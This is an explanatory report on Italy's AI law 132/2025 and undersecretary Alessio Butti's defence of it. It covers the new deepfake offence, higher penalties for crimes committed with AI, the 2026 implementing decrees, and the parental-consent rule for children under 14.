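# Alessio Butti and the rules on deepfakes, children and crime in Italy's AI law

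## Who Alessio Butti is and how he justified the law

Alessio Butti is an Italian politician from Como and a member of Fratelli d'Italia, the right-wing party of Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni. He is undersecretary of state in the prime minister's office, responsible for technological innovation and the digital transition, and runs the Department for Digital Transformation. Some years earlier, when the party was in opposition, it presented him as a deputy and its head of telecommunications policy.

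As undersecretary, he steered Law 132/2025, Italy's national law on artificial intelligence, through parliament and defended it in the press. Its 28 articles cover subjects including hospitals, courts, copyright and venture capital. Three provisions affect ordinary people most directly. One makes it a crime to cause someone unjust harm by spreading deepfakes, meaning images, video or voices that AI has made or altered and that falsely appear authentic. Another raises the penalties for some crimes when the offender uses AI. The third requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI systems.

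### From cabinet bill to law

The cabinet approved the bill on 23 April 2024. Two months later AssoSoftware, the software industry's association, was already calling it the "DDL Butti", or Butti bill, in its *DdL Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024). However, the printed bill, the Camera dei deputati's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), lists Meloni and the justice minister, Carlo Nordio, as its presenters, rather than Butti.

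Butti helped prepare the bill and take it through parliament. He set up a committee of 13 academics under Professor Gianluigi Greco to draft a national AI strategy, and he has said that much of the committee's work went into the bill. He also spoke for the government in the committees of the Chamber of Deputies and on the Senate floor. In the final debate, Andrea De Priamo, a senator from Butti's own party, thanked him for guiding the bill with attention to parliament's requests, and not only those of the majority (Senato della Repubblica, *Resoconto stenografico*, official transcript, 2025).

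The Senate passed a first version of the bill on 20 March 2025. The Chamber amended it and approved it in June by 136 votes to 94, with 5 abstentions, which sent it back to the Senate for a third reading. The Senate gave its final approval on 17 September 2025 by 77 votes to 55, with 2 abstentions. Under the Senate's rules, senators could reopen only the parts the Chamber had changed. The Chamber had not changed Article 26, which contains the new criminal provisions, so no senator could amend the deepfake offence that day. The law appeared in the official gazette on 25 September and entered into force on 10 October.

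### What the AI Act had left open

By then the European Union had its own AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, which applies in Italy without a national law to implement it. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for high-risk systems and imposes transparency duties, including disclosure that a deepfake is artificial. Bertolini (2025), in *Audizione al Parlamento del 6 Maggio 2025*, told the Chamber that the regulation mainly governs product safety and does not cover all the law on AI, and that a certified product remains subject to national law.

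Deepfakes are an example of this gap. The Act's duty to disclose them applies only to people who use AI professionally, so it doesn't cover a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague for his own amusement. Even where the duty applies, the penalty for breaching it is an administrative fine, not prison.

Italy could therefore add crimes without conflicting with the AI Act. Article 1 of the Parlamento italiano's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025) requires courts and authorities to interpret and apply the law in conformity with the Act, and Article 3 rules out new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the Act. Fragasso (2025), who analysed the criminal provisions for the journal Sistema Penale, notes that the government's report on the bill used the word "accompany" to describe how the law relates to the Act.

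### Butti's argument

Butti used this division of labour to justify the law in public. *Intelligenza artificiale, sì alla legge. C'è un miliardo* (Cruciani, 2025), published in Corriere della Sera the day after the vote, quoted him as saying that the EU regulation deals with only some of the questions that AI raises. The Italian law sets principles for every sector, from health to business. It also sets rules in defence, security and criminal liability, which according to Butti lie outside the Union's competence. He therefore called the law "complementary" to the regulation.

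He gave the Catholic daily Avvenire a slightly different version on the same day. As Alfieri reported in *Lavoro, ricerca e diritti fondamentali* (2025), he described the AI Act as dealing with technical procedures and risk assessment without going into ethics in detail. He said the Italian law, by contrast, starts from the country's particular characteristics, such as its many small firms. He listed only defence and security as outside the EU's powers and did not mention criminal liability.

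The omission matters because Butti's claim about criminal liability, as he put it to the Corriere, is too strong. Criminal law belongs mainly to the member states, but Article 83 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the Union to set minimum rules on offences and penalties for certain serious crimes with a cross-border dimension, through directives that each state must write into its own law. The Union used that power in its directive of 14 May 2024 on violence against women, which obliges states to criminalise the sharing of some sexual deepfakes without consent. In the final debate, Julia Unterberger, a senator from the South Tyrolean autonomist group, welcomed the new Italian offence as an important step that the directive also required. A narrower version of Butti's point is sound. The AI Act creates no crimes, so Italy needed its own law to punish people who spread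 harmful deepfakes, though the directive already obliged it to pass one covering some of them.

Defence and security pose a difficulty too, because Article 6 exempts from the law the AI activities that defence, security and cybersecurity bodies carry out for national security purposes. In the Senate, Enrico Borghi of the centrist party Italia Viva argued that either those bodies were not meant to work with AI or they could do so regardless of parliament's text, and he found the second possibility more worrying. So of the three fields Butti named to the Corriere, the law most clearly adds something on criminal liability, which is also where his statement about competence is weakest.

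The other half of Butti's case was the law's purpose. He told Reuters, in a statement Balmer reported on the day of the vote, that the law "brings innovation back within the perimeter of the public interest" and steers AI towards growth, rights and the full protection of citizens. Two weeks later he told the weekly Panorama that innovation now had a clear perimeter of rights, responsibilities and opportunities. According to Da Rold, in *Butti* (2025), he said that critics who saw only red tape in the law made him smile, and that "there was a need for boundaries here" because both the potential and the risks were enormous. He argued that these boundaries help business, because firms that know the rules and their liabilities can invest with more confidence.

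Butti had described the bill more softly in April, when he told the local broadcaster Espansione TV that it was meant "not to control technology" but to keep its development respectful of human beings (*Focus intelligenza artificiale una questione politica*, 2025). This is compatible with his later description, which emphasizes limits more.

### His own words on deepfakes, children and penalties

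The warmest praise of the deepfake offence came from people other than Butti. In the Corriere article, Alberto Barachini, the undersecretary for information and publishing, called the offence an innovative safeguard by world standards and more necessary than ever after recent events. He also spoke of an "Italian way", a phrase that goes back to Meloni, who used it in March 2024, according to the Irish Examiner's *Italy the first country in EU to regulate use of AI* (2025). English-language reports tend to put such remarks next to Butti's statement about the perimeter, so readers may easily credit him with all of them.

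Butti spoke more briefly about deepfakes. He told Avvenire that the law's article on them had been much debated, as had the one on copyright, and that it was aimed at a range of "unbridled liberties" rather than at specific cases. He added that the government had thought of a round-the-clock task force to step in when manipulated content spreads, and he called the subject very delicate and in need of international agreements. The law does not set up such a task force. Lorenzo Basso of the Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, had listed a task force against deepfakes among his side's proposals in the Senate the day before.

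On 20 September, Butti explained to his home newspaper in Como who would act in cases of abuse. The National Cybersecurity Agency would handle technical breaches, and the privacy authority would handle misuse of personal data. The police and the courts would step in if there was a crime, such as defamation or fraud with deepfakes, he told Roncoroni in *I vantaggi dell'"AI Act"* (2025).

Butti made his plainest statement on 10 October, the day the law took effect. He told Astorri, in *Ora un campione italiano dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), that everyone had been struck by the "filth" of certain Facebook groups and deepfake sites, and that anyone who circulated images for that purpose would be punished. He was referring to a scandal the previous summer over websites and a Facebook group where men shared pictures of women without their consent. "Anyone" is broader than the offence as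 written, which requires, among other things, that unjust harm result.

In these five interviews, Butti said nothing about children, including the consent rule for under-14s. He also did not comment on the higher penalties for crimes committed with AI, beyond mentioning criminal liability in general. In the Senate, De Priamo spoke for Fratelli d'Italia in support of protecting minors and promised further steps.

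### The opposition's case and Butti's replies

The opposition Democratic Party, Five Star Movement, Greens and Left Alliance, and Italia Viva announced in the Senate that they would vote against the law. Their speakers argued that it punished a good deal but built very little. They did not ask for the deepfake offence to be removed, and Antonio Nicita of the Democratic Party complained that the majority had never answered his party's own amendments on deepfakes.

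Basso made the point most sharply, saying that the government was introducing new crimes "because they have no cost" while the bill did not address access to computing power, skills, technical standards or the transparency of synthetic content. He cited Article 27, under which the law must not burden the public finances. Borghi also considered harsher penalties an easy gesture, and he objected that parliament was giving the government the power to rewrite criminal law and procedure by decree. Luigi Nave of the Five Star Movement said the bill gave citizens no means to understand and contest automated decisions. Tino Magni of the Greens and Left regretted that the Chamber had deleted a rule requiring public bodies' AI systems to run on servers in Italy. The Partito Democratico's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025) had given similar reasons for the party's vote against the bill in the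 Chamber: too little money, weak protection of workers and insecure sensitive data.

Butti answered none of this in the Senate. The government waived its right of reply, and he spoke only to endorse the rapporteur's negative opinions on amendments. His replies are in the earlier committee records and in the newspapers.

The committee debates appear in the Camera dei deputati's *Bollettino delle Giunte e delle Commissioni parlamentari* (2025). On 16 April Anna Ascani of the Democratic Party called the bill obsolete because it had been meant to anticipate parts of the AI Act that were by then in force. She also objected that the bill's chosen supervisors, the Agency for Digital Italy and the National Cybersecurity Agency, were subject to government influence, although the government might itself use high-risk AI. Butti replied that parliament should approve the text quickly so that its measures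 would not go out of date. He said that the AI Act left states some discretion over supervisors and that no EU country had yet created a special independent authority. (In October he acknowledged that Spain had set up a dedicated agency, but described its choice as similar to Italy's.) He also disputed that other countries were investing far more, arguing that the comparison had to account for the number of years over which they spread the money.

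On 27 May the opposition asked for the law's aims to mention data protection explicitly. Butti answered that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applied whether or not the bill mentioned it, and that the government had discussed the text with the European Commission and with the European Parliament's rapporteurs on the AI Act. The committees rejected the amendment.

A day later the Five Star Movement proposed a definition of "AI bias", the tendency of systems to reproduce prejudices in their data. According to the bulletin of that sitting, the Camera dei deputati's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), Butti refused on the grounds that the AI Act has no such definition and that scientists consider a single one practically impossible. He did agree that data quality needed attention at the source. Giulia Pastorella of the liberal party Azione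 replied that the AI Act does address the effects of bias in high-risk systems, and even lets providers use sensitive data to correct it, so the subject could be included elsewhere in the bill.

Butti used European law in two ways in these exchanges. He cited alignment with the Union to refuse the opposition's additions, and the Union's limited reach to justify the crimes that the government added. These positions are consistent, since the AI Act covers bias in its own way and creates no crimes. But what the law should contain was a political choice that alignment alone could not settle.

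Butti also rejected the criticism that the law was vague. "It is not correct to say that it is generic", he told Avvenire, pointing to a billion euros of public investment, the two agencies already at work and the law's ethical references. This only partly answers the criticism. The billion is a ceiling for investments through an existing state-backed venture capital fund, as Butti acknowledged when he told the Corriere that it would be possible first of all thanks to Cassa depositi e prestiti, the state investment bank. He also did not address the law's delegations of power to the government. Article 24 leaves a fuller set of rules on the unlawful use of AI to implementing decrees, which the government writes within criteria set by parliament.

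### A change of emphasis by late 2026

Butti was still in office in 2026 and still proud that Italy had acted early on AI. In June he said that the EU had named Italy the first country to build a national system of AI governance (Caruso, 2026, *Butti e l'Italia che progredisce nel segno dell'IA*).

In April 2025 Butti gave the risk of rules becoming obsolete as his reason for passing the bill quickly, but by November 2026 he was using it to argue for legislating less. At an event in Rome on 26 November, he compared AI to the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866 and warned that rules risk becoming obsolete before they are approved. He said he and his fellow legislators had therefore followed a long-term approach of "fewer rules, more vision". He described this as what the government had been doing all along and took back nothing about the law. Adnkronos' *Butti* (2026) reports that he discussed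 skills, research and quantum technology, but not deepfakes or children.

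## The crime of spreading harmful deepfakes and the higher penalties for using AI

Article 26 of Law 132/2025 added the deepfake offence to the criminal code as Article 612-quater, which carries one to five years in prison. It also sets higher penalties for crimes committed with AI and makes unlawfully extracting text and data from protected works a minor copyright offence, punishable only by a fine.

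Italian criminal law is not retroactive, so the deepfake offence covers only what people have spread since 10 October 2025. It cannot apply to people who posted the images Butti called "filth" during the previous summer's scandal, unless they have shared them again since then.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

Vaccari (2025) quotes the offence of spreading harmful deepfakes in *Gli attuali profili penalistici dell'intelligenza artificiale alla luce della legge n. 132/2025*. A person commits it by causing unjust harm to someone through "transferring, publishing or otherwise spreading" images, videos or voices without that person's consent. The material must have been falsified or altered with an AI system and be able to deceive people about whether it is genuine.

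The offender must pass the material on. Posting it on a website counts, and so does sending it to one person, because the article also covers transferring it. The material must be an image, a video or a voice, so a false written statement isn't covered. In *I contenuti penali della legge sull’intelligenza artificiale*, the criminal law scholar Lorenzo Picotti reads "alter" as changing something genuine, such as a real photograph. He reads "falsify" as including making something entirely new, so the offence doesn't require an original.

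The offender must have used an AI system, which Law 132/2025 defines by reference to the AI Act. That definition covers automated systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce content, predictions or decisions. Someone who fakes a picture by hand in an ordinary editing program does not commit this offence, even if the result is convincing. Fragasso expects defendants to dispute at trial whether they used an AI system, particularly when they obtained the software illegally and it never went through the AI Act's procedures. She also worries that the definition is broad enough to include tools that nobody would normally call intelligent, though on balance she approves of using the European definition.

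The law requires a capacity to deceive. Vaccari's summary applies this requirement to the AI system, but Picotti applies it to the finished image or recording, and judges it by whether recipients using ordinary discernment could be deceived. His reading fits the text better, since the deception must be about whether the material is genuine, and the power of an AI system doesn't determine how convincing a particular result is.

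The person harmed must be the same person who did not consent. The offender must know that the victim has not consented and must intend the harm. Vaccari notes that he needs no further purpose, such as revenge or profit. Italian courts generally accept that someone intends a result if he foresees that he may cause it and goes ahead anyway, so a person who sends a deepfake "as a joke" could still be convicted.

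As a rule, prosecutors can act only after a formal complaint by the victim, the *querela*. Article 612-quater sets no deadline for the complaint, so the code's general limit applies, which is three months from when the victim learns of the facts. Prosecutors can proceed without a complaint in three situations: when the case is connected with another crime that they must pursue anyway, when the victim is incapable because of age or infirmity, and when the victim is a public authority targeted because of its functions. Picotti suggests online extortion and aggravated stalking as examples of connected crimes.

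### A fake nude in a group chat

Suppose a man takes a photo of an adult colleague from her social media profile, uses an AI app to make her appear naked, and sends the result to an office group chat. The picture looks real, and several colleagues believe it. Gossip spreads, and she stays away from work for some weeks. If she files a complaint in time, this is a fairly clear case under Article 612-quater. He altered an image with AI and spread it without her consent, the image could deceive people, and he can hardly claim that he did not foresee her humiliation.

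Someone who makes a deepfake of another person and keeps it on their own phone does not commit this crime, because they have not passed it on to anyone. That remains true if the person depicted finds it by accident and is badly shaken.

If he prints "fake, made with AI" across the picture before sending it, an ordinary viewer will not take it for a real photograph, so he again does not commit the offence. The woman pictured may feel almost as humiliated, and might still have grounds to complain of defamation, but Article 612-quater covers a fake only if it is deceptive, however degrading it is. A caption typed under the picture would protect him less than a label printed across it, because anyone can forward the image without the caption. A colleague who did so could commit the offence himself.

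The hardest variation is one where no harm can be proven. Suppose the picture looks real, but the others in the chat ignore it, and she hears of it weeks later and can point to no consequence. Under the law's wording, the crime is then incomplete. A prosecutor could at most try to charge the man with an attempt, by showing that he set out to harm her, and the code reduces the penalty for attempts by one third to two thirds. Whether he could be convicted of the full crime depends on how broadly judges interpret "unjust harm".

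### The gap in the older law

Italy already had a law that seems to cover this man. In 2019, parliament added Article 612-ter to the criminal code, which punishes people who spread sexually explicit images or videos without the consent of the person shown. The press calls it the "revenge porn" law.

Fragasso concludes that Article 612-ter does not seem to cover deepfakes. When the Italian legislature wanted to include manipulated images, it did so expressly, as in the rules on child pornography, which have a separate article on "virtual" images of minors. Article 612-ter has no such extension, so before Law 132/2025 the code specifically protected minors, but not adults, against sexual deepfakes. Other offences, such as defamation, were available, but they treat the harm as an injury to reputation. Fragasso argues that a sexual deepfake also violates a person's intimacy, privacy and sexual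 self-determination, no less than a real intimate image does, and she welcomes the new protection for that reason.

This is the best argument for the offence, and it supports Butti's claim that Italy needed its own criminal law alongside the AI Act. But it doesn't explain why the government wrote Article 612-quater so broadly, with no mention of sex or nudity. Fragasso thinks a narrower crime, written for sexual deepfakes and committed as soon as someone spreads them, might have closed the gap more simply.

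### The dispute over "unjust harm"

Fragasso mainly objects that the article refers to harm without specifying what must be harmed. She and Picotti agree that the harm need not be financial. The government's report on the bill referred to damage to self-determination and to the full development of the personality, which is hardly more precise. Fragasso considers the element too indeterminate for a criminal provision, since people should be able to tell from the text what the law forbids. Fiorinelli, whom she cites, called the clause a "clumsy symbolic reaction" to growing public alarm.

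Picotti also criticises the harm requirement, but his reason is that it makes the crime too hard to prove. Related offences are complete once someone has spread the material, whereas here the prosecutor must show that spreading it caused harm and that the offender intended that harm. He proposes reading "harm" very broadly, and suggests that putting a fake online might be harmful in itself because anyone can reach it at once. The word "unjust" would still require the harm itself to violate a legal rule, apart from the wrongfulness of faking and spreading the material.

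This reading would help the colleague who cannot point to any consequence. But it comes close to deleting an element that parliament put in the text, and judges have less freedom to do that in criminal law than elsewhere. It would also make Fragasso's problem worse, because the more broadly "harm" is read, the harder it is to know in advance what the word covers.

The two also disagree about what the crime protects. Fragasso names reputation, intimacy and privacy. Picotti considers these too narrow and sees a new right not to be deceived or adversely influenced by AI. He finds a basis for it in Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. In his view, the right belongs to anyone who receives the fake, as well as to the person it depicts.

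That idea works well for a businessman who loses money because he trusted a cloned voice. It is less convincing for the fake nude, where the members of the chat are deceived but the woman in the picture is harmed. The wording can cover both kinds of victim, because it requires harm to "a person" without specifying the person shown. Fragasso's account better fits the sexual cases, which both scholars treat as the most obvious use of the article.

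Italy's article may also be narrower than EU law requires. Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women, covers people who produce or manipulate material that makes someone appear to take part in sexually explicit acts and make it accessible to the public without that person's consent. The directive requires only that the conduct be likely to cause serious harm, while Italy's article requires harm to have occurred. Fragasso calls this an extra requirement compared with the directive, and Picotti warns that Italy may have to amend the law to comply, which it must do by June 2027.

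In other respects the Italian offence goes further than the directive. It covers non-sexual fakes and private transfers to one person, and the harm need not be serious. But it still leaves out cases that the directive covers. If someone posts a realistic fake nude on a public website and the police find it before it has done any damage, the directive requires the act to be a punishable offence, while Article 612-quater, on its plain wording, would treat it as an attempt at most.

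None of these arguments rests on a court ruling under the new article. In December 2025, two months after it took effect, Vaccari wrote that court practice would have to show whether the new provisions balance protection with proportionate punishment. A reported case would first need to clarify what "unjust harm" means.

### Up to a third more for using AI

Law 132/2025 also adds a common aggravating circumstance, a fact that can raise the penalty for any crime, as no. 11-undecies of Article 61 of the criminal code. It allows an increase of up to one third. The law as first published gave the circumstance a number that a security decree had already used for crimes near railway stations, and the official gazette corrected this a week after the law took effect.

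Using AI is not enough by itself, although it would have been under the original wording of the bill. One of three further conditions must hold:

- the AI system was an "insidious means", because of its nature or the way the offender used it;
- its use hindered public or private defence, for instance by making it harder for the victim to see what was happening;
- its use made the consequences of the crime worse.

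The code already had aggravating circumstances for exploiting a situation that hinders defence and for worsening a crime's consequences, so Vaccari finds the new one partly redundant. Picotti notes that this overlap oddly prevents a judge from applying the new circumstance together with the older ones, because the new one displaces them as the more specific rule and the same fact can count only once. The judge could have applied them together if the law had required only the use of AI. Picotti also asks whether failing to tell people that they are dealing with AI might be enough to make a system "insidious", or whether the courts might require a real capacity to deceive.

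In early 2025, fraudsters used an AI imitation of the voice of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, to persuade Italian entrepreneurs to send money, supposedly as ransom for journalists kidnapped in the Middle East. The fraud predates the law, so the higher penalties for using AI cannot apply to it, but they could apply to a similar fraud today.

Basic fraud carries six months to three years in prison, plus a fine. The judge first sets the sentence for the fraud itself and can then add up to a third, so a two-year sentence could become two years and eight months, and the three-year maximum could become four. Fraud committed remotely with tools that hide the caller's identity may already fall under a more serious form of the crime, which carries one to five years. Adding a third would raise that maximum to six years and eight months. In either case, the judge can weigh mitigating circumstances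 against the increase and cancel it.

The defence could argue against any increase because fraud consists of deceiving someone by tricks, and the cloned voice is the trick. Picotti notes that "insidious means" can overlap with this element of the crime, in which case the basic penalty would already cover the deception. The prosecutor would do better to rely on the second condition and show that the victims had no practical way of recognising the voice as false, or on the third if AI allowed the callers to reach many more people.

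The same difficulty is greater for Article 612-quater. Article 61 excludes circumstances that are already elements of the crime, and both the use of AI and the ability to deceive are elements of this one. A prosecutor could still argue that AI made the consequences worse, for example by letting the offender generate hundreds of different images of the same woman. If a court agreed, the maximum sentence would rise from five years to six years and eight months. But in the ordinary case, such as the single picture in the group chat, the increase should not apply, because it would punish the man twice for the same facts.

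### A heavier penalty that is lighter

The law sets a separate, higher range of penalties for three crimes whenever the offender uses AI, without any further condition. One is attacking citizens' political rights by deception. The other two concern the financial markets, and the legislature made a mistake on one of them.

Article 2637 of the civil code punishes market rigging, which means spreading false news or carrying out sham transactions that could noticeably move the price of unlisted securities or damage public confidence in a bank. The penalty is one to five years in prison, or two to seven if the offender uses AI. Article 185 of the consolidated law on finance punishes market manipulation, the equivalent crime for listed securities. The penalty with AI is also two to seven years, but the ordinary penalty was already two to twelve, so the maximum for the aggravated crime is five years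 lower than for the ordinary one.

Vaccari gives the ordinary range as one to six years, which would make the new range a real increase. Those figures are printed in Article 185, but Picotti explains that a 2005 law had raised them to two to twelve years. The drafters appear to have made the same mistake as Vaccari.

Although the law was meant to punish AI crime more severely, the rule, taken literally, would give a trader a lower maximum sentence if he proved that he had manipulated the market with AI. Picotti believes the maximum for all market manipulation, with or without AI, would have to come down to seven years, because an ordinary crime cannot carry a higher penalty than its aggravated form. He relies on a 2023 decision in which the joint chambers of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for criminal cases, held in a similar situation that a later, milder provision repealed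 an earlier increase in penalties.

Even without the error, the choice would be questionable. Trading firms use algorithms routinely and lawfully, so the use of AI is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular manipulation was. Fragasso adds that a trading system may choose its own strategy, and the harder question is then whether its operator intended the crime at all. She regards aggravating circumstances as an easy way for a legislature to signal concern, much as Lorenzo Basso had argued in the Senate. The market manipulation error supports this view to some extent, since nobody seems to have checked the new penalty against the old one.

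### The decrees of 2026

Article 24 gave the government twelve months to write the implementing decrees. Among other things, the decrees were to create crimes for failing to adopt safety measures, clarify who is criminally liable when an AI system causes harm, and provide tools to block and remove unlawfully generated content. Fragasso and Picotti both objected that these instructions were too vague, because the Italian constitution requires parliament to set the principles when it delegates lawmaking, especially in criminal matters. Fragasso noted that parliament had left the government to decide which conduct related to content removal deserved a penalty.

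The cabinet gave two decrees preliminary approval on 10 June 2026. One dealt with the powers of the national authorities and with AI in training, and the other with police use of AI and with civil and criminal liability, according to Briotti's *Approvato decreto sull'Intelligenza artificiale* (2026). The cabinet gave both final approval on 4 August. The decree on police and liability became Legislative Decree 160/2026, which applies from 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The decree on authorities, inspections and administrative penalties became Legislative Decree 179/2026. It is dated 7 October, three days before the twelve-month deadline, and entered into force on 23 October, according to Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*.

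The main criminal provision is a new Article 437-bis of the criminal code. According to Michelin (2026), in *Sull’AI l’Italia punta al penale e preoccupa le Big Tech*, it punishes anyone who fails to adopt technical safety measures or adequate human oversight for high-risk AI systems, when this endangers life or public or individual safety. It also covers unlawful tampering with such systems, and in some circumstances extends to gross negligence. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, according to Troccoli (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale, arrivano i primi reati specifici*.

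The reference to gross negligence matters because Fragasso had warned that the person assigned to supervise an AI system could become a scapegoat for failures they had no real power to prevent. Several scholars had proposed holding supervisors liable only for gross negligence, although Fragasso doubted that AI supervisors should have a special rule.

An unnamed industry source told Michelin that the real issue was this article and that "in Italy criminal law is everywhere". Others in the sector expected more legal uncertainty for developers and firms, contrary to Butti's argument that clear boundaries encourage investment.

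Article 437-bis does little for the woman in the group chat, because it covers dangerous systems rather than humiliating pictures. She would probably want the picture taken down first, and it is much less clear how the decree helps with that. NT+ Diritto's summary of the main changes lists amendments to the criminal code and criminal procedure, a presumption in civil cases that a breach of the rules caused the damage, and real-time biometric identification with a judge's authorisation. It does not list the removal of content, which was the only instruction in Article 24 aimed directly at material like deepfakes.

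## Parental consent for children under 14

Under Article 4 of Law 132/2025, a child under 14 needs the consent of whoever exercises parental responsibility to access AI technologies and for the processing of personal data that follows. People aged 14 to 17 can consent for themselves to the processing of data connected with their use of AI, if they can easily find and understand the information about it. The law requires this information to be in plain language and to make clear the risks and the right to object.

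An earlier version of the bill, printed by the Italian Parliament, required a parent's consent only for access. The final text also required it for data processing, and added references to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Italy's privacy code.

Children under 14 can use AI if a parent permits it. The law firm Bird & Bird overstates the rule in *Le norme italiane sull'Intelligenza Artificiale*, summarising it as a prohibition on children under 14 using AI.

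### What is new compared with the GDPR

The age of 14 was already in Italy's privacy code, which since 2018 has let children consent to an online service's use of their data from that age. Article 8 of the GDPR sets the age at 16 but lets member states lower it to no less than 13. For children under 14 in Italy, a parent must consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts, given the available technology, to verify that a parent did.

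Article 8 of the GDPR applies only when a company offers an online service directly to a child and relies on consent as its legal ground for using the data. The GDPR allows other grounds, such as performing a contract with the user or pursuing a legitimate interest, and a chatbot company that validly relies on one of these does not need a parent's consent under Article 8. The Italian rule has no such limit. Italy's privacy authority, the Garante Privacy, had already narrowed this gap somewhat in its case against Replika, a virtual companion chatbot, by ruling out a contract as the ground for processing minors' data.

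The Italian rule also covers access to AI, regardless of what happens to the user's data. If a family installed an AI model that ran offline on a laptop and sent no data to any company, the GDPR would hardly matter, but a 12-year-old would still need a parent's consent to use the model.

What counts as access is less clear. Law 132/2025 defines AI systems and AI models, but not "AI technologies", the term used in Article 4. If the term means the same as AI systems, it could include translation tools and video recommendations, which children use every day without thinking of them as AI.

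### One child, three AI systems

If a 12-year-old girl wants to use a general chatbot, her mother's spoken permission is probably enough for access under Article 4, which doesn't prescribe a form of consent or assign anyone the job of checking her age or collecting consent. But if the company relies on consent to process the girl's data, the GDPR requires it to be able to prove that consent, and a conversation at home leaves no record. The company would have to ask the girl's age, contact a parent and keep a record of the answer. European data protection authorities accept an email to the parent when the risk is low and expect stronger proof when it is high.

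If the girl enters a false date of birth, the company will treat her as an adult and never contact her mother. Whether the company has broken the GDPR depends largely on whether asking for a date of birth was an adequate check.

The next day she uses an AI writing aid in her school's app. The school knows her age and how to reach her parents, so it could easily collect consent. But a state school normally processes pupils' data to perform its public task, for which the GDPR does not require parental consent. Article 4 has no exception for schools, so on a literal reading the girl still needs her parents' consent. A cautious head teacher would ask all the parents at the start of the year and need another exercise for pupils whose parents refused.

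Suppose a child under 14 types a question into a search engine without signing in or asking for AI, and the site displays an AI-written answer above the links. To apply the consent rule literally, the search company would have to establish the age of everyone who uses its site, including adults, and so collect more personal data in order to protect children's data.

Article 4 sets no penalty for failing to ask for parental consent and no method of age verification, and the criminal provisions in Article 26 do not cover the consent rule. The privacy authority could still fine a company under the GDPR for using a child's data without a valid legal ground, by up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But that fine would apply only to the misuse of data, not to a breach of the requirement of consent for access, which is the newest part of the rule.

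A company could also cite Article 3, under which the law creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act. The AI Act does not require parental consent, so the company could argue that it has to do only what the GDPR already required. The privacy authority could reply that Article 4 concerns children's access and data, rather than the technical requirements for AI systems. The word "principles" in Article 4's heading makes it harder to read a detailed duty into the article.

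### What the regulators and the 2026 decrees have done

The implementing decrees could have settled who must do what. The Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), an opinion on the draft decree on authorities and training, describes three articles on schools. They cover teaching pupils to use AI responsibly and training teachers, including on how social media affect children's wellbeing. The opinion mentions no procedure for parental consent or age checks, and the authority did not propose adding one. It did complain that it had too little funding for its many tasks.

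According to Studio Cataldi, the final decree's substantive protections cover training, employment and intellectual property. The other decree deals with policing and liability. In a June communiqué reproduced by the builders' association ANCE (2026), the government also announced €100 million for training teachers to prevent digital addiction and the manipulation of minors. That may help children more than a consent form would, but it does not address how chatbot companies should identify users under 14.

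The communications regulator, AGCOM, has age verification rules, but only for pornography. On 7 April 2026 an administrative court in Rome partly annulled them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit alleging unlawful extension of age verification obligations under AGCOM Resolution 96/25/CONS*. Aylo Freesites had challenged their extension to providers established in other EU countries. An Italian procedure for chatbots could face the same objection, since several of the largest AI companies serve Europe from Ireland.

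In practice, enforcement depends on the privacy authority and the GDPR. The authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, partly because it had no age verification, although OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13. It later fined Luka, the American company behind Replika, €5 million, according to the Garante Privacy's *AI*. Luka has challenged the decision in court. Replika had no age check until February 2023, even though the company had declared that minors could not use it, according to the EDPB's *AI*, a summary by the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities.

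In the most recent case, the authority fined Character Technologies €158,000 in July 2026. The company owns Character.AI, a service on which users create and talk to virtual characters. Mancino (2026) reports in *Intelligenza artificiale e minori, il Garante rafforza le tutele* that the company had told the authority that it asked for a date of birth and was supposed to block users under 16 in the European Economic Area. When the authority tested this in April 2025, a would-be Italian user who declared an age of 15 could still register. The authority concluded that asking for a date of birth is not enough, because users can easily get round it.

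In the test, the system admitted someone who had given an age below the company's own limit. That is a more basic failure than the one Mancino takes it to show, which is that self-declared ages are unreliable. Children who lie about their age are a harder problem, which a working date-of-birth check would not solve.

Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Character Technologies EUR 158'000 and ordered compliance measures* lists breaches of several provisions, including those on informing users, data protection by default and assessing risks in advance, but not of Article 8, on children's consent. The authority can therefore act against weak age checks without proving that a particular child lacked a parent's consent. But it could already do this before Law 132/2025, and it ran its test six months before the law took effect.

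Companies have also set their own age limits. OpenAI has made a version called ChatGPT for Teens the default for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI tries to recognise minors automatically, restricts some answers and strengthens parental controls, according to La Repubblica's *OpenAI lancia ChatGpt per gli adolescenti*. A 13-year-old in Italy is old enough for this version but still needs a parent's consent by law. Automatic recognition could catch some children who enter a false date of birth, but it will also make mistakes, particularly in telling a child of 13 from one of 14.

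### Is the rule worth having?

Butti did not discuss the consent rule in his interviews about the law, but there is a reasonable case for it. Mancino (2026), in *Minori e chatbot*, describes adolescents who ask chatbots for advice on relationships or tell them about problems they struggle to share with other people. Parents have an interest in knowing whether their child does this, whatever legal ground the company uses to process the data. Keeping the age at 14 also spares families a second age threshold.

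The main objection is that the rule cannot be enforced. The liberal party Azione (2023) raised the same objection to the privacy code in a bill on minors and social media. The party noted that the code already required parental consent below 14 but provided no effective age checks, so children could gain access by declaring a false age. Law 132/2025 extended the consent requirement to AI without adding effective age checks.

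Supporters can reply that a legal standard is useful even when many people evade it, because it gives parents a reason to ask questions and regulators a starting point. Better technology may also help. Mancino notes that the EU is working on tools that would let people prove they are over 18 without revealing their name or full date of birth. This would make it harder for a 12-year-old to pose as an adult, though it would not show that the adult who consents is the child's parent.

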